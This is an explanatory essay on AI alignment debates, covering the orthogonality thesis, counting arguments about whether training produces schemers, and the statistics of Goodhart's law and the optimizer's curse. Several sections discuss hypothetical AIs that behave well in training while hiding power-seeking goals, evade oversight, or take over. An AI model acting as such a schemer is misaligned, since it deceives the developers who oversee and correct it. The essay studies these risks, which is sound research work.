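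He thinks a motive of this kind can be slightly wrong and still be safe. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in certain other cases. Such a difference matters only if it leads the AI to do something catastrophic in a dangerous situation it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize cats in a way no human does, and trick images can fool it, but it may still be reliable enough for everyday use.

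The comparison is weaker for an AI that pursues a goal of its own. A cat classifier doesn't look for pictures that will fool it, but a system trying hard to make money has a reason to find the gaps in any rule that gets in its way. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying. He also sees no easy way to set the strength of such a rule. If it is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, but if it is absolute, the AI may become so preoccupied with the slightest chance of lying that it is useless.

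Part of his remedy is to limit what AIs can do. An AI with thousands of ways to take over will probably find one that its rules don't cover, but an AI with very few may not. He is therefore most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives, and wants people to get out of that situation quickly if they ever enter it.

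On this view, the worst danger depends on whether builders choose to give an AI long-term goals and let it optimize them very hard. Customer demand partly constrains that choice. Carlsmith expects customers to want AIs that pursue results over several years, such as making a company profitable, and accepts that this creates some incentive to seek power. But he sees little commercial demand for an AI that tries to shape the whole future of the universe.

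### Whether solvability depends on the facts

All of these writers treat the difficulty of alignment as something people could learn more about by studying AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has suggested that whether alignment is solvable at all may not be an empirical question. He reasons that if he wrote some code and it was searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake. He compares this to insecure software, which programmers produce by default but which still results from avoidable errors. He doesn't have the same intuition about bridges. When asked whether an engineer should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he first wonders why that would be possible.

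In an online exchange, a questioner objected that almost any disaster is preventable in this sense. Someone who pulls the pin from a grenade and sits on it could have chosen not to, and so could an amateur who puts his head in a lion's mouth. But the questioner distinguished these cases from the bridge, because some loads are too heavy for any bridge, whereas an expert trainer can handle the lion.

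Christiano answered that saying the failure can be prevented is a substantial claim, unless preventing it just means not running the AI. A builder can always avoid misalignment by making something useless, but Christiano's intuition is about systems that still do the work people want from them. He calls it only plausible that whether alignment can be solved for such systems doesn't depend on the facts. The comparison with insecure software supports him up to a point. Programmers can trace a security hole to a particular error once they find it, but they have often found it only after an attack.

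### Where the views part

Both sides accept that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals. They disagree mainly about which goals training will produce. Carlsmith notes that language models learn from human writing what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave well. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of a gene, so evolution couldn't make them want to spread their genes. He thinks this difference makes human concepts more likely to shape what AIs want, though he still finds it plausible that their motives will be strange.

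Carlsmith also partly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about proxies. He accepts that a flawed goal leads to disaster under extreme optimization, but he disagrees with them about how much optimization an AI will apply. They expect a superintelligence to find takeover so easy that even a slight desire for power would lead it to take over. He thinks that limits on its options and an aversion to certain actions could outweigh that desire.

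The sides also disagree about whether people can give an AI a goal that it will act on in new situations. An AI can understand its instructions without being motivated to follow them. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how well 2025 models followed instructions in situations unlike their training. He complains that pessimists count every case of bad behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count good behaviour as evidence against it. Yudkowsky would reply that the behaviour of a harmless AI is little evidence of how a dangerous one would behave.

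They may disagree most about whether people could correct mistakes in time. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next. This requires each generation to be aligned, not merely prevented from doing harm while people watch it, because people will eventually give AIs tasks they cannot check. Carlsmith thinks that if a few copies of an AI misbehaved, people could use the many others to help. Soares replies that with a powerful enough AI "you die if you get it wrong", which leaves no chance to retrain it. Byrnes adds that an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some people might not use it.

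## Whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

The usual argument that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He suggests that an AI's only basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of π forever.

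Discussions of the thesis often mix three claims:

1. For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it could exist.
2. Such an agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than an agent with some other goal. This is what Arbital calls the strong form of the thesis. It allows for only one extra difficulty, which is how hard the goal itself is to achieve.
3. The AIs that people train will in fact have arbitrary goals, unrelated to what their builders want.

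The first is an existence claim and the third is a frequency claim. Bostrom argues only for the first, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers of defending the modest claim that intelligent agents could be unfriendly, then relying on a much bolder one, that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated and alignment is therefore extremely unlikely.

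### Changing the goal but not the skill

The simplest argument for the first claim uses an agent with three parts. A world model predicts what each action would cause. A utility function gives each outcome a number. A search procedure then finds the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only the utility function depends on what the agent wants.

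Suppose an AI runs a workshop that has enough steel wire for either a batch of paperclips or a batch of dental braces. The AI's world model predicts how well each machine will work.

| Action | Prediction | Expected paperclips | Expected children treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 90% chance of 10,000 paperclips, otherwise nothing | 9,000 | 0 |
| Make braces | 80% chance of braces for 50 children, otherwise nothing | 0 | 40 |

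The AI makes paperclips if its utility function counts paperclips, and it makes braces if a programmer changes the function to count children treated. Its knowledge of the machines and its method of comparing actions stay the same. With either goal, if it learned that the brace machine worked only half the time, it would lower the expected number of children treated from 40 to 25.

Arbital gives a more extreme example based on a remark by the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In Arbital's version, one action destroys everything except Hume's little finger, and the other scratches the finger. Two agents could agree about these effects and still rank the actions in opposite orders, because predicting what an action will do doesn't determine whether an agent prefers it.

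Anyone who claims that every superintelligence must become kind therefore has to explain why none could have this three-part structure. Researchers have written exact formulas for such agents, and each formula leaves the utility function open. The formulas require far too much computation to run. According to Arbital, the most advanced design in early 2017 that could also reason about changing itself needed time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it considered. A process that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps needs about 10³⁰⁸ steps when n is only 10. But nobody knows of a reason, according to Arbital, why a practical version should exist for agents that value happiness but not for those that value paperclips.

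Another argument, which needs no formulas, is that if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would also keep eating, because they would need to stay alive to make paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem, so it should also be able to solve it.

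These arguments are better than pointing out how many possible minds there are, because even a very large set of possible minds may contain none with a given property. Arbital observes that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances for some mind to have the property. A sceptical commenter replies that there are infinitely many integers, and none has two different prime factorizations.

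### Goals that don't fit

Bostrom and Arbital both admit exceptions.

- A very simple system may lack the memory to represent a complex goal, or the processing power to act on it.
- A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.
- Some goals give an agent nothing to work with. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nor could anyone work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible.
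- Some goals dictate the agent's motives as well as the result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

Some designs may rule out further goals. For example, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt it to care about creating diamonds in the outside world. This doesn't contradict the first claim, which requires only that some design can have the goal. But it would matter to a builder who had no other design.

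The sceptical commenter on Arbital's entry worries that the thesis becomes true by definition if its defenders exclude every goal that turns out to be incompatible with intelligence. Some of them exclude circular preferences, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reply in the same discussion is that the arguments about AI still work without every goal, as long as the remaining goals include both making paperclips and being friendly to people.

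### Moral knowledge and reflection

Some philosophers hold that there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands such a fact must be motivated to act on it. If both claims are true, a superintelligence would presumably discover these facts and so become good. This objection to the orthogonality thesis depends on both premises. Someone who believes in moral facts but thinks people can understand them without caring about them can still accept the thesis.

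Bostrom replies that an agent could be very good at planning and still lack some other faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony on a future Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could be excellent at scheduling all his dental surgery for Tuesdays, which is the kind of skill Bostrom means by intelligence.

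Arbital replies that a paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, doesn't have to answer any moral questions. It needs to know how many paperclips each action would produce, which is a question of fact. It might also predict perfectly what people will say about right and wrong. Even if it still didn't truly understand morality, that wouldn't make it any worse at producing paperclips.

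The existence of moral facts would not by itself refute the first claim. An objector would also have to show that caring about morality is necessary for some practical ability, such as designing a power station. A believer in moral facts might argue that a mind that ignored them would be defective in the same way as a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, which would be a poor engineer. But wrong sums lead to wrong predictions about bridges and engines, and indifference to morality need not.

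Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for danger from superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass humans is about general intelligence, which lets humans ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about a narrower skill at achieving given goals. An AI with only the narrower skill might never surpass humans, while one with general intelligence might reject a silly goal.

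Defining intelligence differently doesn't make a system less powerful. Arbital points out that if an AI can build structures around stars to collect their energy, it is dangerous whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. But Müller and Cannon's challenge also concerns ability, since a system might need to reflect on its goals to become that powerful.

However, reflection need not change an agent's goals. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he doesn't want people murdered and would expect to murder them after taking it. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would decide against starting to care about people, because it would predict fewer paperclips if it did. People often change their minds when they reflect, but they have many values and can use some to criticize others, which an agent with a single goal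 cannot do.

Bostrom lists some cases in which an agent would choose to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or discard part of a goal that took up too much storage and hardly ever mattered. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. These changes need not bring the agent closer to human values unless its existing goal already favors them.

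### The price of an unusual goal

The strong form adds that an agent with a strange goal would be at no special disadvantage. In the discussion of Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, for example, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano preferred a stricter standard, requiring the gap to shrink toward zero as the systems became more sophisticated.

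Christiano suggested several ways the strong form could fail. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop some of them from multiplying in ways that hinder its goal. An agent that only wanted to spread could avoid some of that work. A useful learning method might naturally optimize an agent's own sensory signals, so that directing the method at the outside world would always take extra resources. Complex goals might also take slightly more resources to pursue than simple ones, because the parts of a large system would have to store and communicate them.

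Christiano did not think that a small handicap would matter much. In his simplest model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. If productivity commonly varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of winning. The handicap would matter more with many competitors, or over a long period in which good and bad luck evened out. He also warned that people can easily argue that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

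Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, interprets the strong form to mean that the program for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a fixed amount. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs and values. For example, an animal needs a sufficiently complex brain to be social, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty.

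Learning can also change the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. Suppose an agent wants as much phlogiston as possible, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. When it discovers that phlogiston doesn't exist, it needs a new goal, and the old one may not determine what that should be. Taylor believes greater intelligence will bring many such changes, which she thinks would distort existing human values so much that aligning a superintelligence with those values is impossible.

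But Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goal as they become more intelligent. She thinks something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible. One reader replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which people would endorse. Taylor answered that people would have less influence than that suggests, and only over a translated version of their values. Her argument is a better reason to doubt the second claim than the first. It applies most clearly to an agent that acquires its goals before it understands the world well, because that agent has the most translating to do.

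*Orthogonality is expensive* summarizes another argument about efficiency, from Beren Millidge. A system able to take on any goal would have to keep information that its current goal didn't require, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. This is a reason not to expect trained AIs to have a general planning engine with a replaceable goal. It doesn't refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which would hold if one specialized agent could make paperclips efficiently and another could make braces efficiently.

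### Values as a guide to what matters

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that intelligence depends on values from the start. He explains that animals evolved their knowledge and their values together. The bitter taste of a berry both warns an animal of poison and makes it spit the berry out. Values also affect how animals see the world, since animals notice dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the rest.

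Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs a filter for relevance because it can't consider everything that might happen. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has no fixed list of moves. A paperclip maximizer that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, hurricanes and nesting birds, and how each remedy might cause new problems. Heylighen concludes that an agent with one overriding goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, whereas an agent with many overlapping values could pick out what was relevant.

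This shows that a planner can't examine everything, but not that it needs humane values. Chess programs defeat the best human players, although their only aim is to win, because they can estimate which lines are worth examining. Heylighen accepts that such rules of thumb work in narrow domains, but doubts that they carry over to new ones. An agent in the open world would need a broader sense of relevance. But it could learn that rust ruins paperclips as part of learning how to get them, just as a factory manager can know this while caring only about his salary.

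Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn to continue texts written by people and absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He says there is zero chance that a model asked for the most productive paperclip factory possible would propose using human flesh as raw material. This argument is about the goals of systems trained this way, and leaves open what goals other designs could have. Human writing also describes crimes and cruelty. Heylighen says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, so he doesn't think values absorbed from text are enough to make a model safe.

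### From possible goals to likely ones

The third claim is about the goals that trained systems will have. It requires a probability distribution over goals, which a list of possible goals doesn't provide.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, precisely defines a random goal. He assumes a finite list of outcomes and assigns each a utility between 0 and 1. One of his conditions is symmetry, which means that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change the probability of the assignment. Ties aside, each outcome is therefore equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If people would welcome only one outcome out of 1,000, an agent with a random goal has a 0.1% chance of liking it best.

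That figure depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose the one welcome outcome comes in 999 versions that differ only in the colour of the park benches. There are now 1,998 outcomes, and people would welcome half of them. The chance that the agent's favourite is a welcome outcome has risen to 50%, although the agent has not changed.

Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, and he doesn't claim that training selects goals at random. He asks whether agents with most possible goals would seek power as a means to achieving those goals. Nathaniel Sharadin, whom he cites as a sceptic, criticised such arguments in 2024. They disagree about what follows from an agent's goals, so the orthogonality thesis could be true whichever of them is right.

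*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 essay, compares the problem of random goals to a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives three answers:

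- The chance is 1/3 if someone picks two random points on the circle and joins them.
- It is 1/2 if someone picks a random radius and a random point along it, and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius.
- It is 1/4 if someone picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the midpoint of the chord.

The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, which goals a trained AI is likely to have depends on its training process, including the network's design, the data, the rewards and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Builders choose these things, so the third claim could be true of one training method and false of another.

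Yudkowsky and Soares do claim that current training methods will give AIs strange drives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. The orthogonality thesis can't supply such a theory, since it implies only that AIs with these drives are possible.

### Counting schemers

Carlsmith tried to estimate one part of the distribution in an earlier report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because it hopes to gain power later. It can earn high rewards with almost any long-term goal, because giving the right answers is part of its plan, whereas other AIs need fairly specific goals. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so Carlsmith argued that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

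In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A network that has learned some training examples could do almost anything on new ones, and far more of these possibilities are wrong than right. By the same reasoning, networks should memorize their training data and fail on new examples.

A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁹⁶⁵⁶¹ functions get every training problem right. Almost all of those functions are useless on other problems, yet networks trained on addition do learn to solve new problems.

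Training can reach the useless networks. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples. The bad networks often had weights similar to those of the good one, but ordinary training still avoided them.

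Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument rests on the false assumption that every possibility is equally likely. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith told them he found a looser version more persuasive, in which scheming deserves some weight simply because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be many ways to end up with a network that memorizes.

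Some readers defend a corrected form of counting, which counts settings of the weights instead of functions. Many different settings produce the same simple function, so counting them gives reason to expect networks to learn simple patterns that work on new examples. The same method might still favour schemers. Suppose a program has 100 bits, and 60 of them describe a capable planner that pursues whatever goal the other 40 encode. There are 2⁴⁰ such programs. If describing helpfulness takes 20 of those 40 bits, only 2²⁰ of the programs are helpful, or about one in a million.

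The calculation assumes that training resembles drawing programs at random and that the AI can already plan and deceive. One defender of it concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts somewhat against schemers. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices that it could escape.

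The parody also has a weakness, because researchers can catch a network that memorizes by testing it on new examples, but a capable schemer would pass the same test. Success on new examples therefore shows that training doesn't choose functions at random, but not why a well-behaved AI behaves well.

Belrose and Pope would question whether there is always a further fact about why an AI behaves as it does. They regard a goal as a convenient description of behaviour, not a separate part inside the AI. For example, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they see no need to decide which it is really aiming at. They may be right about the frog, but people will still want to know what an AI does when two goals that both fit its past behaviour would lead to different actions. Belrose and Pope agree that it is an open question which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar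 situations.

The discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* reached more agreement. A defender of counting argued that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent, only a tiny fraction would make it friendly. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker the further the count is from how developers train real systems. The defender said that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

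### Room for good goals

The thesis also allows for good goals, so MIRI cites it as a reason to think that people can build a friendly AI. Arbital qualifies this as it does the paperclip case, saying that a superintelligence could be kind to the extent that people could work out how to be kind if paid a billion dollars, and provided that kindness required something physically achievable.

The orthogonality thesis could be false in a way that makes alignment impossible, although people who hope it is false usually imagine that intelligence would lead to goodness. For example, if every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care only about its own survival, nobody could build a friendly superintelligence. Christiano gives significant probability to a less extreme version, in which only some goals remain stable in a powerful AI and human-friendly ones may not be among them. If the thesis fails,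 he thinks it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

Even if human values are stable, developers have to build them into an AI. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand or calculate π than one with human-like values. A programmer can write a short test for whether a digit of π is correct, but nobody has written one for whether a life is going well.

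## The shortfall from selecting on a noisy measure

A developer who can't reliably test for the true goal has to choose by a proxy. If the proxy is noisy, the chosen option tends to fall short of its score, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Under simple assumptions, a short calculation gives the expected shortfall.

Suppose the true value G of a random option is normally distributed with mean zero and variance a. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where the discrepancy ξ is independent of G and normally distributed with mean zero and variance b. We want to find the average true value of an option that scores m.

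The score could have come from any true value g together with a discrepancy of m − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−g²/2a − (m − g)²/2b).

The exponent is quadratic in g, so among options that score m, G still follows a normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives g/a = (m − g)/b, and therefore

E[G | M = m] = a/(a + b) × m.

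The rest of the score is, on average, discrepancy. When a = b, half of any high score is luck.

Developers of language models often select answers in this way. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose N is 1,000 and a = b = 1. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41 and the top score averages about 4.58. The true value of the top-scoring answer averages half that, about 2.29. Selecting on true values would give an average of 3.24, and picking at random would give an average of zero.

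The top answer is therefore worth 2.29 less than its score and 0.95 less than the best answer available. The developers could avoid the disappointment by expecting less, but their answer would still be worth 0.95 less than the best one.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the disappointment as a general problem in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so the winning estimate is too high on average.

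Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes an example in which every option is worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. The analyst is disappointed each time but loses nothing, because no other option was better.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart and whose estimates again have a standard deviation of 1.

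| Distance between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper put the disappointment at a distance of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision. He agrees with a reader that it resembles the winner's curse in auctions. When several contractors bid for a job, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money.

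Demski and Garrabrant treat the optimizer's curse as another name for regressional Goodhart. The two share a cause, but the example with equal options shows that disappointment can occur without any loss in the true goal. The loss usually matters more for alignment, although a developer who overestimates a system's quality may also deploy it when it would be better not to.

### What Bayesian correction can do

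Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates using Bayes' rule. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the value of options of this kind and how accurate the estimates are, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's average value given its estimate, and ranks the options by those averages. In the example of the 1,000 answers, this means multiplying every score by a/(a + b), or one half. The top answer's score falls from 4.58 to 2.29, which is what the answer is worth on average, so there is no longer any disappointment on average.

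But halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the developers choose the same answer as before and still lose 0.95 compared with the best one. No other way of using the scores would do better on average, because they don't contain the information needed to find the best answer.

With normal errors, the correction changes the choice only if the options differ in their noise or their priors. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is marked 50, and that estimate is exact. The estimates on the other nine can be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them is 60. Someone who takes the estimates at face value chooses the box marked 60, but all nine uncertain boxes actually hold 45 coins. With a correction that pulls the less reliable estimates strongly towards a typical value, they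 would choose the box marked 50 instead.

When priors differ, the candidate with the higher score can also have the lower expected ability. Suppose that a = b = 1 within each of two groups of job candidates, but true ability averages 1 in one group and 0 in the other. A candidate from the stronger group who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1.5, while one from the weaker group who scores 2.5 has an expected ability of 1.25.

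Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which the correction helps even though every option has the same prior and the same kind of noise. Each option's true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the measurement adds or subtracts exactly 10 with equal probability. A score of 11.5 almost certainly means a true value of 1.5, while a score of −7.5 almost certainly means 2.5, so the Bayesian correctly chooses the option with the lower score. This works because the errors have a recognizable pattern, which normal errors lack.

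They also say that the correction often takes too long to calculate, and that its result can be trusted only if the prior allows for the way the world really is. For example, developers who thought b was 0.25 when it was really 1 would multiply the top score by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so they would expect 3.67 and get 2.29. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks this problem would probably be as serious for a superintelligence, since the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

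### Why a fading correlation can be harmless

The score becomes a poorer guide among the options that score highest. With a = b = 1, the figures are as follows.

| Options kept | Correlation between score and true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The correlation falls because the top options have similar scores, so the small differences between them are mostly noise. But the top options are still better on average than the rest, and their average true value keeps rising as the selection gets stricter.

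El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between the measure and the true value approaches zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. They estimate that it stays strong as long as the fraction of options kept is larger than about exp(−a/2b), where a is the variance of the true values and b is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a fifth of the standard deviation of the true values, that fraction is about four in a million.

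These results assume that the discrepancy doesn't depend on the true value. Real errors often do, as when reviewers give excellent work more credit than it deserves. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi keep both variables normal but give them a covariance c, which is positive if better options tend to have higher discrepancies. The covariance of G and M is then a + c, and the variance of M is a + b + 2c. Dividing one by the other gives the slope, which is how much the expected true value rises for each extra point of score:

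E[G | M = m] = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

When c = 0, this is the earlier formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the true values vary more than the discrepancy does, the correlation among top scorers still vanishes while the goal rises without limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

They also describe negative covariance as good for the goal, because an option with a given score is then worth more. This can be misleading, since negative covariance also makes high scores rarer. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope is 1 if c is −0.25, but only 0.71 if c is 0.25. Yet the top scorer of 1,000 options is worth about 2.81 on average with the negative covariance and 3.06 with the positive one.

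### When the errors reverse the result

Majka and El-Mhamdi require that a > b, or Var(G) > Var(ξ), but the version of the result in their appendix omits this condition. It matters because selection on the proxy does harm whenever a + c is negative. The covariance c can't exceed √(ab) in size, and √(ab) is less than a when a > b, so the condition guarantees that a + c is positive. When b > a, the sum can be negative.

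For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2, or −0.25, so each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less of what the developers want. The top scorer of 1,000 options would again score about 4.58, but it would be worth about −1.15, which is worse than a random choice. The scores have the same distribution as in the example with a = b = 1, where the top scorer was worth 2.29, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

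However, better options in this example score lower on the proxy on average even before any selection, and developers could discover this by carefully checking a random sample. As long as both variables are normal and the proxy correlates positively with the goal, stronger selection on the proxy keeps improving the average result. The condition that a is greater than b is sufficient for a positive correlation, but not necessary.

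It isn't enough for the discrepancy to be uncorrelated with the goal, which is a weaker premise than independence. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers true values within a fixed range and normal errors that average zero at every true value but whose spread depends on that value. As N grows, best-of-N sampling converges on the true value with the widest spread of errors, because it produces the most extreme scores. Suppose that true values run from −2 to 1 and that the spread is proportional to their distance from zero. The errors are widest at −2, so enough selection leads to the worst options available. Heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values more often than normal ones, can also make strong selection useless or harmful.

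### How much of the shortfall a builder can avoid

An optimizer that can't always identify the best option will sometimes choose a worse one, so on average it gets less than it would with perfect information. This basic loss occurs whether or not the distributions are normal and however the AI is built, and it applies equally to a person, a company or a superintelligence. It disappears only when the information is good enough to settle the choice, which is sometimes the case. With three options 3 apart, noisy estimates already identify the best one 98% of the time.

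The size of the loss is much easier to influence. With independent normal errors, the top scorer of N options is worth, on average, a/√(a + b) times the average maximum of N standard normal draws. More search therefore always helps on average, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) for that average maximum. If a = b = 1, searching a million options instead of 1,000 raises the winner's average worth from 2.29 to only about 3.44.

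For the same number of scores, developers can get a better result by scoring fewer answers more accurately. Suppose they can collect 4,000 scores. If they score 4,000 answers once each, the top-scoring answer is worth about 2.56. If they score 1,000 answers four times each and average the results, b falls from 1 to 0.25 and the top-scoring answer is worth about 2.90. Majka and El-Mhamdi likewise suggest combining several proxies to reduce the noise.

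Averaging removes only the errors that the scores don't share. If half the error variance came from a misconception common to all reviewers, b would never fall below 0.5, and the winner of 1,000 would be worth about 2.65 even with unlimited reviewers.

In experiments with learned proxies, the payoff also depends on the quality of measurement. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), "gold" scores stand in for the true goal, and proxy models learn to approximate them from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons between answers. The researchers optimized against each proxy by different amounts, then fitted the largest improvement in the gold score as a linear function of the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that fit, more data keeps raising the best achievable result, but each further gain takes more comparisons than the last. The gold scores departed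 from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes, so the exact figures for normal variables are only a rough guide to such systems.

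## When strong optimization of a proxy does harm

When a proxy correlates with the goal and its errors are normally distributed, selecting harder on it keeps improving the average result, though more and more slowly. In the more serious case, called extremal Goodhart, the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme scores, so further selection gains nothing or makes things worse. Whether this happens depends largely on how often the proxy's errors are very large.

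The tail of a distribution is its extreme end. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly. Human height has a light tail, and nobody is three times as tall as average. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people have many thousands of times the average.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose half of all options are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). Each option's score M is its true value G plus a random error ξ, which has the same distribution for good and bad options. A builder keeps only the options that score at least m. The table gives the share of kept options that are good under three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with P(ξ > x) = e⁻ˣ, and a power law with P(ξ > x) = 1/x² for x above 1.

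| Minimum score m | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

To pass a threshold of m, a good option needs an error of at least m − 1, and a bad one needs an error of at least m. When m is 10 and the errors are normal, the good option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. With exponential errors it is about 2.7 times as likely, however high the threshold. With power-law errors it is only 1.23 times as likely at m = 10, because an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9. As m rises further, this advantage almost disappears, and the share of good options among those that pass falls towards the 50% that a random choice would give.

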